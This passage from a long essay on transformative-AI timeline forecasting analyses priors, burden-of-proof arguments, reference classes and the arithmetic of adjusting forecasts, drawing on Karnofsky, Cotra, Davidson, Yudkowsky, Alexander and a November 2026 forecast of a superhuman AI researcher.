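Under Cotra's definition, a forecast of TAI is also a forecast of much faster economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than two centuries. Karnofsky estimates that AI able to automate nearly all the work of advancing science and technology might raise annual growth to 100% or more. If such a change were near, growth should arguably be speeding up already, but in the richest countries it has stagnated. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable argument and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that TAI will arrive by 2036.

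His main reply is that two centuries are too short a record. Over all of economic history, growth has mostly accelerated. A larger economy supported more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy larger still. One report he cites, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, extrapolates this acceleration and projects explosive growth sometime between 2043 and 2065. Another, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, fast enough to double the economy in under three years. It concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible.

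The projection to 2043–2065 is weak evidence on its own. The model behind it doesn't fit the suddenness of the industrial revolution well, and economists disagree about whether the historical record shows steady acceleration or a few separate periods with different growth rates. The feedback between people and ideas has also weakened, because people have fewer children as they become richer. AI could restore it by doing the work of additional people, but whether AI will be able to do that is what a timeline model is meant to predict.

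A sharper argument for scepticism is that economic growth has slowed. Since 1965 the world economy has doubled about three times, but its growth rate has fallen from about 6% a year to about 3%. In earlier history, three doublings usually brought faster growth, so the acceleration may have ended for good. Karnofsky accepted that the slowdown matters. Going by current economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5% to 10%.

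From that starting probability, a forecaster needs a likelihood ratio of roughly 20 to 40 to reach two-thirds, several times what Davidson's prior requires. This burden applies fully to forecasts of TAI in Cotra's sense, but less to forecasts of AI that can do all cognitive work and has yet to speed up the economy. This may be why the superforecasters in Hadshar's comparison gave a lower probability for the definition that required a surge in growth.

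### The record of AI hype

Another argument for a low starting probability is that enthusiasts have predicted human-level AI many times before. If those earlier waves of prediction all failed, the latest one probably will too. Karnofsky checked this against *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, a historical review by Open Philanthropy, and found fewer waves than the argument assumes.

According to the review, excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, and later accounts often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions of that period were. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because many had learned from the earlier disappointment. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks. Karnofsky concluded that expectations were probably too high once, from 1956 to 1973,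 and that this doesn't justify a massive burden of proof today.

The starting probability depends on how many waves of prediction have failed. As a rough illustration, suppose we apply Laplace's rule to whole waves instead of years. After one failed wave, the next has a one-in-three chance of being right, and a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise that to even odds. After five, the chance is one in seven, and the ratio needed is 6. The burden of proof is therefore modest even on the sceptic's version of history.

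The review has its own weaknesses. Karnofsky acknowledges that nobody outside Open Philanthropy reviewed it, whereas academics did review Davidson's prior and the report on explosive growth. All of these studies came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead at the time. The review's author also admitted being unsure whether critics of the early optimism would have seemed persuasive at the time. People living through a wave of hype may be unable to recognise it, which is a reason for caution even if there has been only one such wave.

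### Why the reference class decides the answer

The table compares the numerical priors. The claim is either Karnofsky's 15% probability of a galaxy-wide civilisation or his two-thirds probability of TAI by 2100.

| Starting point | Prior | Claim | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One century among tens of millions | under 1 in 10 million | 15% | over 1.7 million |
| One century, given that we live early in history | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | about 180 |
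| Current economic trends | 5–10% | two-thirds | about 20 to 40 |
| Effort and failure since 1956 | 20% | two-thirds | 8 |

These burdens can't be multiplied together, because they are different ways of assessing overlapping claims and share some of the same facts. For example, the failure of the 1960s predictions is part of the 64 years without AGI that Davidson already counted.

The differences between the rows are far larger than most disagreements about evidence. Suppose three people agree that everything known about AI has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of TAI by 2100. If their priors are 20%, 7.5% and 0.1%, they end up with probabilities of 67%, 39% and 0.8%. They could argue about computing prices and brain sizes without noticing that they disagree only about the priors.

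No rule determines the correct reference class. This century could be grouped with all centuries, with the few that have had computers, or with those in which a large, well-funded field is trying to build AGI. A narrower class usually gives a better prior, but the details that narrow it are also evidence. For example, someone who raises their prior because AI research is young and growing fast can't use that fact again when they update.

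Some reference classes are so broad that they would exclude almost anything new. Most people who claim that their cause has enormous stakes are wrong, and so were the many religious groups that expected the world to be swept away. Karnofsky objects that if some people do live in the most important century, a habit of dismissing all such claims would reliably lead them to the wrong conclusion. A sceptic can answer that strong enough evidence will overcome a low prior, but Karnofsky doubts that overwhelming evidence will always be available when people need it. His objection is a good reason to prepare for an unlikely event, but not to assign it a higher probability.

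Davidson's solution is to spread weight over several reference classes. Someone who gives priors of 20% and 0.1% an equal chance of being right has an overall prior of about 10%. With the same likelihood ratio of 8, they reach 47%, which is much closer to the 67% reached from a prior of 20% than to the 0.8% reached from a prior of 0.1%. To keep the probability of TAI this century below 5% after that evidence, they would have to be about 97% sure that the lower prior is right.

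## Whether doubt about a model justifies a later date

Even someone who has no low prior for TAI may want a later date than their model gives, simply because the model could be wrong. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The model may be wrong.
2. If it is wrong, we have to fall back on another view of when TAI will arrive.
3. That view puts TAI later than the model does.

If all three are true, the median should be later than the model's. Let c be the probability that the model is sound, M(Y) its cumulative probability for year Y, and F(Y) the cumulative probability under the fallback view. Then:

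P(Y) = c × M(Y) + (1 − c) × F(Y)

The first premise is true of every timeline model. The second is hard to avoid, since someone who rejects a model still has some expectation about the future. Together they only place the combined median between the model's and the fallback's. Before the earlier of those two medians, M and F are both below 50%, so P is too, and after the later one all three are above 50%. Whether doubt moves the median earlier or later therefore depends on the third premise alone.

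In the invented example below, a forecaster starts with a median of 2045. In the "widened" column, she decides she was too precise and doubles every date's distance from 2045. In each of the last two columns, she keeps 70% weight on the original forecast and puts 30% on another view. The later view is that TAI will arrive only after 2053, and the earlier view is that it will arrive before 2037.

| TAI by | Original | Widened | 30% on a later view | 30% on an earlier view |
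|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 10% | 25% | 7% | 37% |
| 2041 | 25% | 38% | 18% | 48% |
| 2045 | 50% | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| 2049 | 75% | 63% | 53% | 83% |
| 2053 | 90% | 75% | 63% | 93% |
| Median date | 2045 | 2045 | 2048 | 2042 |

Widening the forecast leaves the median unchanged but raises the chance of TAI by 2037 from 10% to 25%. A forecaster who doubts her model in this way therefore has more reason to prepare for early arrival.

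### Humbali's argument

In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue criticising Cotra's report, a character called Chris Humbali tries to do without the third premise. Yudkowsky expects AGI well before 2050, while Open Philanthropy's median is about 2050. Humbali points out that Yudkowsky concentrates his probability in fewer years, which gives his forecast lower entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability). Humbali says that, to the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards higher entropy, and therefore towards a later median.

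Yudkowsky replies with a more extreme case. Our species went at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might guess it will take about 50,000 more. That forecast has much higher entropy than Open Philanthropy's. But it implies a roughly 99% chance that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits he would call anyone who made that claim overconfident.

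Raising a forecast's entropy can make its median later or earlier. If a forecaster gives equal probability to each year from 2027 to 2046, the median is the end of 2036. Spreading the probability evenly over 2027–2066 moves the median to the end of 2046. If another forecaster gives equal probability to each year from 2057 to 2076, the median is the end of 2066. Spreading the probability evenly over 2027–2076 moves it 15 years earlier, to the end of 2051. Humbali's rule produces a later date for Yudkowsky because his forecast is early and TAI can't arrive in the past, so the forecast can spread almost only into later years.

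Humbali then claims that a median 30 years away expresses about as much uncertainty as anyone can have, because a later median would mean that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one that it probably will. But the same reasoning works for any period. If the question is whether AGI will arrive within ten years, the median that avoids taking sides is ten years away.

Finally, Humbali supplies the missing premise by declaring his own forecast the base rate everyone else should fall back on. Yudkowsky regards it as one more guess, based on reasoning he has already rejected. When Yudkowsky asks whether he should defer to the person in the street instead, Humbali says he should defer only to people Humbali finds credible.

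This refutes the general rule, but some people could still have reason to move towards 2050. Yudkowsky says Cotra's report didn't influence his estimate at all. Someone less sure of their own judgement could reasonably give the report some weight, and if their median were 2035, that would be a reason to move it later.

Yudkowsky did make his own dates a little later, because he had noticed that events tend to take longer than he expects. That pattern is evidence about the direction of his errors, which Humbali's argument lacks. He also stressed that Open Philanthropy had not made Humbali's argument. He was thinking of someone he had recently met who was puzzled that he hadn't moved his opinions towards the foundation's.

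### Doubt as reassurance

Scott Alexander named a related mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, written when GPT-4 was new. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander says that people used it for years to dismiss early dates for AI. His main example, though, is an argument about danger by the economist Tyler Cowen, who had claimed that nobody can foresee the effects of such a radical technology and that existential risk from AI is only one distant possibility among many.

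Alexander looked for a version of Cowen's argument that would work. One candidate was a low base rate, since none of a hundred or so major inventions has killed humanity. But he could answer with a different reference class, the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. Another candidate was to give every possible outcome the same probability, so that human extinction gets 1% if it is one of a hundred outcomes. But that number depends on how finely someone divides up the other outcomes. People make a similar mistake about timelines if they conclude that TAI is unlikely to arrive soon because it is unlikely to arrive in any particular year.

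A third possibility was that a claim has no chance of being true until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. They also had no evidence that it didn't, but they assumed by default that it didn't and opposed precautions.

His own default for a statement about which someone knows nothing is 50%. This doesn't produce a timeline, because giving 50% to TAI within ten years and 50% to TAI within a hundred leaves no probability for the ninety years in between. A forecaster has to know or assume something to arrive at any date, early or late.

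In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander accused many of Cotra's critics of the same fallacy. He wrote that they had noticed her model could fail and went on believing there was nothing to worry about. He doesn't name these critics, so it is hard to tell how common the mistake was. The largest known error in Cotra's model, its assumption of slow algorithmic progress, made her dates too late. But the bug in the AI 2027 model made its dates too early, so neither example justifies a general rule for correcting the next model.

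### Reasons to expect errors in one direction

Some people have a reason for the third premise. Karnofsky wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that his case against earlier dates would rest mostly on "a lack of strong affirmative arguments" for them and a burden of proof. A weak argument for an early date should leave the probability low if the right fallback is a prior like Davidson's, or the common intuition that TAI is nowhere near.

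Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability of TAI within ten years. A model whose prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise it to 50%. If she then finds faults that reduce the ratio to 3, her probability falls to 25%. Doubt makes her date later because she started with a lower probability than the one she reached after seeing the model. If she had started at 80% and a model had lowered her probability to 50%, the same kind of doubt would raise it again.

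Karnofsky's case also depends on the arguments available at the time. He was writing in late 2021, before METR had measured the length of tasks that AI could complete and before AI companies had much revenue. Someone who applied the same burden of proof today could reach earlier dates if they found the newer evidence convincing.

The other main reason for moving a forecast later is a selection effect. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* assumes that people's forecasts reflect both what they know about AI and how optimistic they are by temperament. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, so its members tend to give dates that are too early. AI Impacts thought this bias amounted to decades and was stronger among researchers working on AGI.

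To see how large the correction could be, suppose temperament makes half of all people give dates 20 years too early and the other half 20 years too late. If the optimists are three times as likely to enter the field, they make up three-quarters of it, and its average date is ten years too early:

0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20 = 10

Nobody knows the real numbers, and people outside the field are a selected group, just as insiders are. Someone who finds TAI absurd is unlikely to spend years studying it, so temperament may influence outsiders' late dates as much as it influences insiders' early ones.

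Lifland used to make this correction. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he generally assumed that people in AI and AI safety were "selected for short timelines", according to the AI Futures Project. By mid-2024 his median was 2035. He thinks the last change, from 2038 to 2035, came partly from spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Under his earlier assumption, he would have discounted their opinions. He may have learned from their arguments or got used to their dates, but he doesn't say which.

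Lifland describes the rule in the past tense but never explains why he stopped using it. His more recent corrections to models mostly have specific reasons, and they move the date earlier as well as later.

Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls that in 2015 he distrusted the case for transformative AI because it relied so heavily on abstract reasoning and extrapolation. He now thinks this reasoning worked "shockingly well in this case". He still considers it risky, and cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where it went badly wrong. His change of mind doesn't refute the selection effect, because people in a field can lean towards early dates and still be closer to the truth than outsiders who know less.

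People can also be right that AI will matter but wrong about when. Yudkowsky took AGI seriously decades before most people did, but in 1999, when he was about nineteen, he gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate for "seed AI transcendence", the point at which a self-improving AI surpasses humans. The selection effect most plausibly explains errors about timing like this one, and Matthews's point does little to counter that explanation.

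### What a burden of proof means for action

In law, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Jurors who think a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should acquit him, but the acquittal gives them no reason to believe he is innocent. Similarly, a regulator may keep a medicine off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe, even if the regulator thinks it probably is. These rules reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. Convicting an innocent person, for example, is worse than freeing a guilty one.

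People who say that the burden of proof lies on those who predict early TAI may mean that early arrival is improbable, or that nobody should have to act on the prediction without better evidence. The second claim doesn't follow from the first.

A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* suggested that the burden of proof may belong to people who expect TAI soon when we estimate the date, but that when we decide what to do, it should probably belong to people who want to do nothing. The commenter's reason was that anyone who thinks TAI is more than a generation away will find it too easy to postpone preparations. Someone who agreed said they often act as though 10 to 15 years remain, partly because they think their work would make the most difference if that were true.

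A simple calculation separates the two questions. Suppose some preparation costs 1 unit and, if TAI arrives by 2036, averts an expected loss of 20. If p is the probability of arrival by 2036, preparing is worthwhile when

20 × p > 1, or p > 5%

| Forecast | Median date | TAI by 2036 | Expected loss averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2022 | 2040 | 35% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Biological anchors model | 2052 | 17% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
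| Davidson's combined prior | after 2100 | 8% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| An invented sceptic | after 2100 | 3% | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The medians in the first and third rows are more than 60 years apart, but both forecasts support preparing. Adjusting for the burden of proof changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the 5% line. For example, the decision would change if the adjustment lowered the probability from 8% to 4%, but not from 17% to 10%.

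The usual reply is that expensive or irreversible measures need stronger evidence, and the same calculation supports it. A measure that costs 10 instead of 1 requires a probability of 50%. If a measure costs only 1 but does 10 units of lasting damage when TAI has not arrived by 2036, the break-even point is

20 × p = 1 + 10 × (1 − p), so p = 11 ÷ 30, or about 37%

None of the forecasts in the table reaches that. Waiting for more evidence is also more valuable when a step can't be undone, although waiting may be irreversible too if TAI arrives in the meantime.

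The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* recommends plans that would still work if AGI came soon, but advises against actions that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast turned out to be badly wrong.

In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US argues that most changes in forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong enough proposal. Her group campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models until it is safe to continue. She is probably right about preparations that take few resources, since the probability can change a great deal and still be high enough to justify them. The case for a pause depends more on timelines, because a longer pause has greater downsides. Someone who expected TAI in fifty years could accept her whole argument about safety and still want the pause to start later.

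### Who bears the burden in 2026

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that caution about evidence no longer favours late dates. He thinks people who prefer clear empirical trends to hunches and fragile chains of argument had good reason to be sceptical ten or even five years ago. Even Cotra's model, which used real data, relied on a debatable analogy between brains and training runs. METR's measurements rest on fewer contestable assumptions, and AI companies' revenue rests on fewer still, because customers who use AI every day are paying for it. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and Schubert puts the burden of proof on those who expect that. He accepts that new technical obstacles or political intervention could cause such a slowdown.

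Some of Schubert's own evidence counts against his view. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, even assuming that AI would outperform top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. Schubert gives this less weight because he suspects the respondents had not thought much about the question. He may be right, but cautious people usually defer to expert surveys, so he has to explain why they shouldn't here.

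Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on Schubert's post, puts the burden of proof back on people who expect the trend to last. Revenue could be growing because of an investment bubble, or because narrow AI is useful without leading to AGI. Bouchard argues that extending a trend without a causal explanation of why it should continue is "not empiricism", and that if a few years of strong growth at a company like Tesla were extended forever, the company would take over the world economy.

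Business experience gives Bouchard some support. Another commenter quoted an analysis of fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. At that pace, a company growing 200% a year would be growing only 25% to 59% a year after three doublings. A sharp slowdown is therefore normal, so it seems odd to demand special proof from people who expect one.

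But AI companies have not followed the normal pattern. The same commenter noted that Anthropic's revenue grew by around 800% in 2025 and then tripled in one quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about 80-fold. By early May, revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year. The commenter expected this growth to slow within months, but called it strongly suggestive of imminent TAI, though not proof.

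Even at a slower rate of tenfold a year, $45 billion would grow to exceed today's world economy of somewhat over $100 trillion before the end of 2029. The trend must therefore break within a few years unless AI transforms the economy first. Schubert and Bouchard could agree on that and still disagree about how large the industry will be when growth slows, and deciding who bears the burden of proof wouldn't answer that question. A third commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Anyone who took the bet would have to settle on odds, which means stating a probability.

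## How far the adjustments move the date

People who lower a forecast because of the burden of proof rarely say by how much, but Karnofsky did. On most topics, if he would be mildly surprised if something didn't happen, he gives it a 60–65% chance. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, but he considers the burden of proof here "significant though not overwhelming", so he lowers the figure to about 50%.

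In odds, 60% is 1.5, 65% is about 1.86 and 50% is 1, so by moving from 60–65% to 50% he multiplied the odds by between 0.54 and 0.67. The factor is 0.6 if we start from 62.5%, the middle of his range. This correction is mild, since a single piece of evidence 1.7 times as likely if TAI comes by 2060 as if it doesn't would cancel it.

Karnofsky says he shades his "estimates" on this topic but gives the unshaded figure only for 2060. If he used the same factor for every date, dividing his odds (the probability for divided by the probability against) by 0.6 gives his unshaded probabilities: about 16% by 2036 instead of 10%, 62.5% by 2060 instead of 50%, and 77% by 2100 instead of two-thirds. With straight lines between those points, his unshaded median would be about 2054, so the burden of proof moved his median roughly six years later.

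### Four methods on one curve

The same amount of doubt can have very different effects, depending on how a forecaster applies it. The calculations below illustrate this and are not anyone's published forecast. They use the rounded figures in Cotra's 2020 report (18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100), joined by straight lines and starting from zero in 2020. Astral Codex Ten now describes a date in the 2050s as implausible and places most current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so the curve here only illustrates the arithmetic.

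A forecaster could subtract 12.5 percentage points from every probability, as Karnofsky did for 2060. She could multiply all the odds by 0.6. She could keep 70% of the weight on the curve and put 30% on Davidson's semi-informative prior, which gives 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Or she could delay every date by a fixed number of years.

| Adjustment | TAI by 2036 | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 | Median date |
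|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 50% | 80% | 2050 |
| Subtract 12.5 points | 6% | 38% | 68% | 2071 |
| Multiply the odds by 0.6 | 12% | 38% | 71% | 2071 |
| Mix 70/30 with the prior | 15% | 38% | 62% | 2075 |
| Add 5 years | 12% | 39% | 77% | 2055 |
| Add 21 years | 0% | 10% | 67% | 2071 |

We can infer little about a forecast's median from its probability of TAI by a given year, or the other way round. Four of the five adjustments leave almost the same probability of TAI by 2050, but their medians range from 2055 to 2075. Three of the five give a median of 2071, with probabilities for 2036 ranging from zero to 12%.

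Subtracting percentage points is easy to do mentally but works badly at the ends of the curve. It removes more than two-thirds of the chance of TAI by 2036 and less than a sixth of the chance by 2100. Before about 2031, when the baseline is below 12.5%, it gives negative probabilities.

Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project made an adjustment of this kind in August 2026. His model gave an automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. That felt too confident to him, so he took about ten points off each. The first cut multiplies the odds by 0.64, close to Karnofsky's factor, and the second multiplies them by about 0.44. Ten points lowers the odds more at 90% than at 70% because it roughly doubles the chance that the coder won't arrive by the date.

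Multiplying the odds avoids impossible probabilities. For any single date, it is also how Bayes' rule adjusts for contrary evidence, so it suits a forecaster who thinks some general consideration counts against the claim.

A mixture suits a forecaster who has a particular alternative in mind. It lowers the baseline by 30% of the gap between the baseline and the prior. That gap is 10 points in 2036 and 60 points in 2100, so the probability falls by 3 points in 2036 and 18 points in 2100. A forecaster who mixes therefore gets a later median than one who multiplies the odds, but a higher probability of TAI by 2036. When advising a government on what to have ready by 2036, the forecaster with the later median would have more reason for concern.

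Adding years makes sense when the doubt is about a delay, such as the time it takes to build a data centre. It is too strict for general doubt about a model because it rules out early dates. A delay of 21 years, for example, rules out TAI before 2041, which few people with only general doubts would want to claim.

### Converting points into years

A simple rule connects the size of an adjustment to the shift in the median. If a forecaster takes 12.5 points off the curve, the adjusted curve reaches 50% when the original reaches 62.5%. The delay is the time the original curve takes to climb those extra 12.5 points:

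shift in years ≈ points removed ÷ points gained per year after the median

The baseline rises by only 0.6 points a year after 2050, so a 12.5-point adjustment moves the median by 12.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 21 years. On a curve that rises by 4 points a year, the same adjustment moves it by about three years. If the slope changes during the years the median moves across, the divisor should be the average slope over those years.

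| Curve | Points per year near the median | Delay from removing 12.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline after 2050 | 0.6 | 21 years |
| Karnofsky's figures with the shading removed | 2 | 6 years |
| An invented steeper curve | 4 | 3 years |
| Kokotajlo's for AGI, early 2026 | about 9 | about a year and a half |

The last row uses Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term, which puts 35% of the probability in the four years from January 2029.

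The rule also explains why the same doubt can change one forecast much more than another. In January 2026, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than his model's, according to the AI Futures Project. On a curve as steep as Kokotajlo's, a delay of that length lowers the probability by about 13 percentage points, slightly more than Karnofsky's shading does. On the flat part of the baseline, it would lower the probability by less than one point.

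Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier in the three months before *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Anyone with a similarly steep forecast should expect a few months of ordinary evidence to move their median about as far as a decision on the burden of proof would.

The size of the shift can also depend on its direction. The baseline rises by about 2.3 points a year before 2050 and much more slowly afterward. Adding 12.5 points would therefore bring the median forward by only five and a half years, to the middle of 2044, while removing 12.5 points pushes it back by 21 years. If two people disagreed with the baseline by equal amounts in opposite directions and quoted only their medians, one would seem to disagree much more than the other.

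This asymmetry is common in timeline forecasts because they tend to have long late tails. A sceptic's correction falls on the flat part of the curve and gives a strikingly late date, such as 2071, which may reflect the shape of the tail more than the strength of the sceptic's reasons.

### Corrections that cancel

Forecasters who think a model is biased toward late dates and also accept a burden of proof have to adjust in both directions. If someone adds an independent route to TAI with a 20% chance of success by 2050, as in the many-routes argument, the baseline's 50% rises to 60%. Applying Karnofsky's factor then lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.9, a probability of about 47%.

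The order of the two adjustments matters. If she shades the 50% first, it falls to 37.5%, and adding the other route brings it back to 50%. Shading last applies the burden of proof to the claim that TAI will arrive by any route, while shading first applies it only to the modelled route. Someone whose doubt comes from how extraordinary TAI would be should shade last, because TAI is equally extraordinary however it arrives. Someone who distrusts only the brain-based estimate of computation should shade first.

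We can also calculate how the median moves if the second route's chance reaches 20% by the early 2040s and then stays there. Adding the second route alone moves the median to the middle of 2044, and the shading alone moves it to 2071. Applying both, with the shading last, gives 2055. Simply adding the two separate shifts would give 2065, which is too late because the curve bends, so the size of each shift depends on where it starts.

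*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra's median includes two offsetting corrections of this kind, but she did not publish the size of either. If her burden-of-proof adjustment was as large as Karnofsky's, her probability for 2050 would have been 62.5% without it. To raise the model's 50% to 62.5%, she would have needed a second route with a 25% chance. Karnofsky says he adjusts for the burden of proof more than she does, so both corrections may have been smaller.

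Keeping the median at 2050 can therefore depend on two judgements that a reader may not share. With the illustrative adjustments used here, a reader who accepts the many-routes argument but sees no burden of proof should put the probability of TAI by 2050 at 62.5% and the median in the mid-2040s. A reader who accepts the burden of proof but doubts that the other routes add anything should put the probability at 37.5% and the median around 2071. Only someone who accepts both corrections, at about equal strength, has a reason to stay at 2050, and many people who quote that date have probably considered neither.

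Even if the adjustments cancel out at the median, they needn't cancel out at other dates. In the early years, the second route might still be undeveloped while the burden of proof applied in full. The probability for 2036 would then be lower than the model's, even though the median had not moved.

### The same caution counted twice

A cautious person can adjust a forecast's inputs, the model's output, and the published estimate. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but someone who makes all three because of the same doubt has counted that doubt three times.

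Adjustments are hardest to notice when they are made to a forecast's inputs. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast when the automated coder would arrive, partly by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. After a correction for one unusually strong model, the part of the speed-up above 1 was doubling about every three and a half months.

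Kokotajlo used more cautious figures. He put the current speed-up at 2. He put the doubling time at five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20.

| Inputs | Part above 1, now | Part above 1, automated coder | Doublings needed | Time per doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | 3 | 19 | 2.7 | 3.5 months | 9 months |
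| Kokotajlo's | 1 | 19 | 4.2 | 5 months | 21 months |

Counting from mid-August 2026, the staff reports give May 2027 and Kokotajlo's inputs give May 2028, so his date already includes a year of caution. Adding another year to his date because Anthropic's employees may overstate how useful their own product is would count the exaggeration twice. Adding a year because the last few coding tasks may be much harder to automate than the earlier ones would address a different doubt.

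Cotra had also already chosen a cautious rate for algorithmic progress, so anyone who moved her median to a later date because algorithms might improve more slowly than expected was counting the same adjustment twice.

Repetition matters because the effects accumulate. Here is the baseline again, with the odds multiplied by 0.6 at each stage:

| Times applied | TAI by 2036 | TAI by 2100 | Median date |
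|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 80% | 2050 |
| Once | 12% | 71% | 2071 |
| Twice | 7% | 59% | 2089 |
| Three times | 5% | 46% | after 2100 |

Three people who each consider themselves only mildly sceptical can reduce an 80% chance of TAI this century to below 50% without any of them making an unreasonable judgement. The modeller picks a cautious input, the author lowers the resulting probability, and the reader, unaware of either adjustment, lowers it again.

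One can tell whether two adjustments are separate by asking what discovery would make each unnecessary. If a reliable measurement of programmers' productivity would remove both, they are the same adjustment, but if it would remove only one, both may be justified. Forecasters have to publish their reasons along with their numbers for this test to work, and Karnofsky's "burden of proof" is too general a reason to test. He might have been allowing for past hype, for the strangeness of the claim or for faults in the model. A reader who lowers Karnofsky's 50% by the same factor gets 37.5% by 2060, but can't be sure how much of that reduction Karnofsky had already made.

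### Reading a forecast from November 2026

These questions are easiest to keep apart if we take them in a fixed order: the milestone, the condition, the statistic, whether the date works as a bound, and the adjustments already made. The forecast Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November 2026 is a useful example because many people have repeated it as "superintelligence in 2027".

The forecast's main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers. AI that can automate all white-collar work is a separate, later milestone. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's report on Anthropic, the main evidence behind the forecast, concerns only the first milestone. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will speed up but think that progress beyond it will have to wait for something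 else, such as data from other fields. METR's report provides no evidence about that later progress.

Neither milestone is TAI in Cotra's sense, which also requires much faster economic growth. Zvi lists other meanings of "timelines", including the time until AI affects the physical world and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mistaking one milestone for another can move the date more than any adjustment in this section. The largest shift in the first table above was 25 years, while the two milestones in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were more than 60 years apart.

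The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a reader sees a one-in-five chance of a slowdown that would rule out such a researcher in 2027, a conditional probability of 60% becomes an overall probability of 48%, and "likely" becomes "slightly unlikely". The authors also call for an industry-wide pause, and the more people they persuade, the less likely their assumption is to hold.

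The authors say that the superhuman researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, which means a cumulative probability above 50% by the end of that year. Zvi reports that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The authors give a 35–65% probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This range appears to be the spread of their individual probabilities. If so, at least one of them thinks such AI probably won't arrive by then.

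Whether 2027 works as a latest likely date depends on the method. The authors compared several:

| Method | Superhuman researcher | Known omission or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
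| Staff reports of AI's help with their work | mid-2028 | No further speed-up; staff may exaggerate |
| Davidson's toy model | during 2027 | Assumes better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Depends heavily on one estimate |

The first three methods are biased towards late dates in one respect, because they leave out the feedback from better AI to faster research. But a soft upper bound also needs sound inputs, and all of these methods rely on a short period of unusually fast progress, so none of their dates can safely serve as a bound. Requiring the full model to also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 moved its forecast later.

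The forecast is presented as an overall estimate, so a reader who moves it later simply because models can be wrong may be repeating an adjustment it already includes. Doubts about the evidence are a better reason to adjust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and that the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Outsiders can't check the estimate, and Cotra, who now works at METR, has herself called for far more concrete evidence.

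Tadepalli suggests that some of the acceleration came from more computation for experiments. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration instead of METR's 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be 2^0.5, or about 1.4, instead of 1.7. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds evidence from OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is a reason to doubt that the whole industry is moving at Anthropic's pace, but it doesn't directly contradict METR's finding, because the article uses little or no data from Anthropic.

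The forecasters' earlier model is also evidence. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, which had the earliest dates, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Getting from 4% to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 24, which is a large update to base on an estimate that METR itself considered very rough. The forecasters' large revision therefore makes sense only if they also lost confidence in the August model, and they have started looking for what was wrong with it. A reader who never trusted that model has less reason to resist the new estimate. Zvi takes this view and thinks many of the people now changing their forecasts should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

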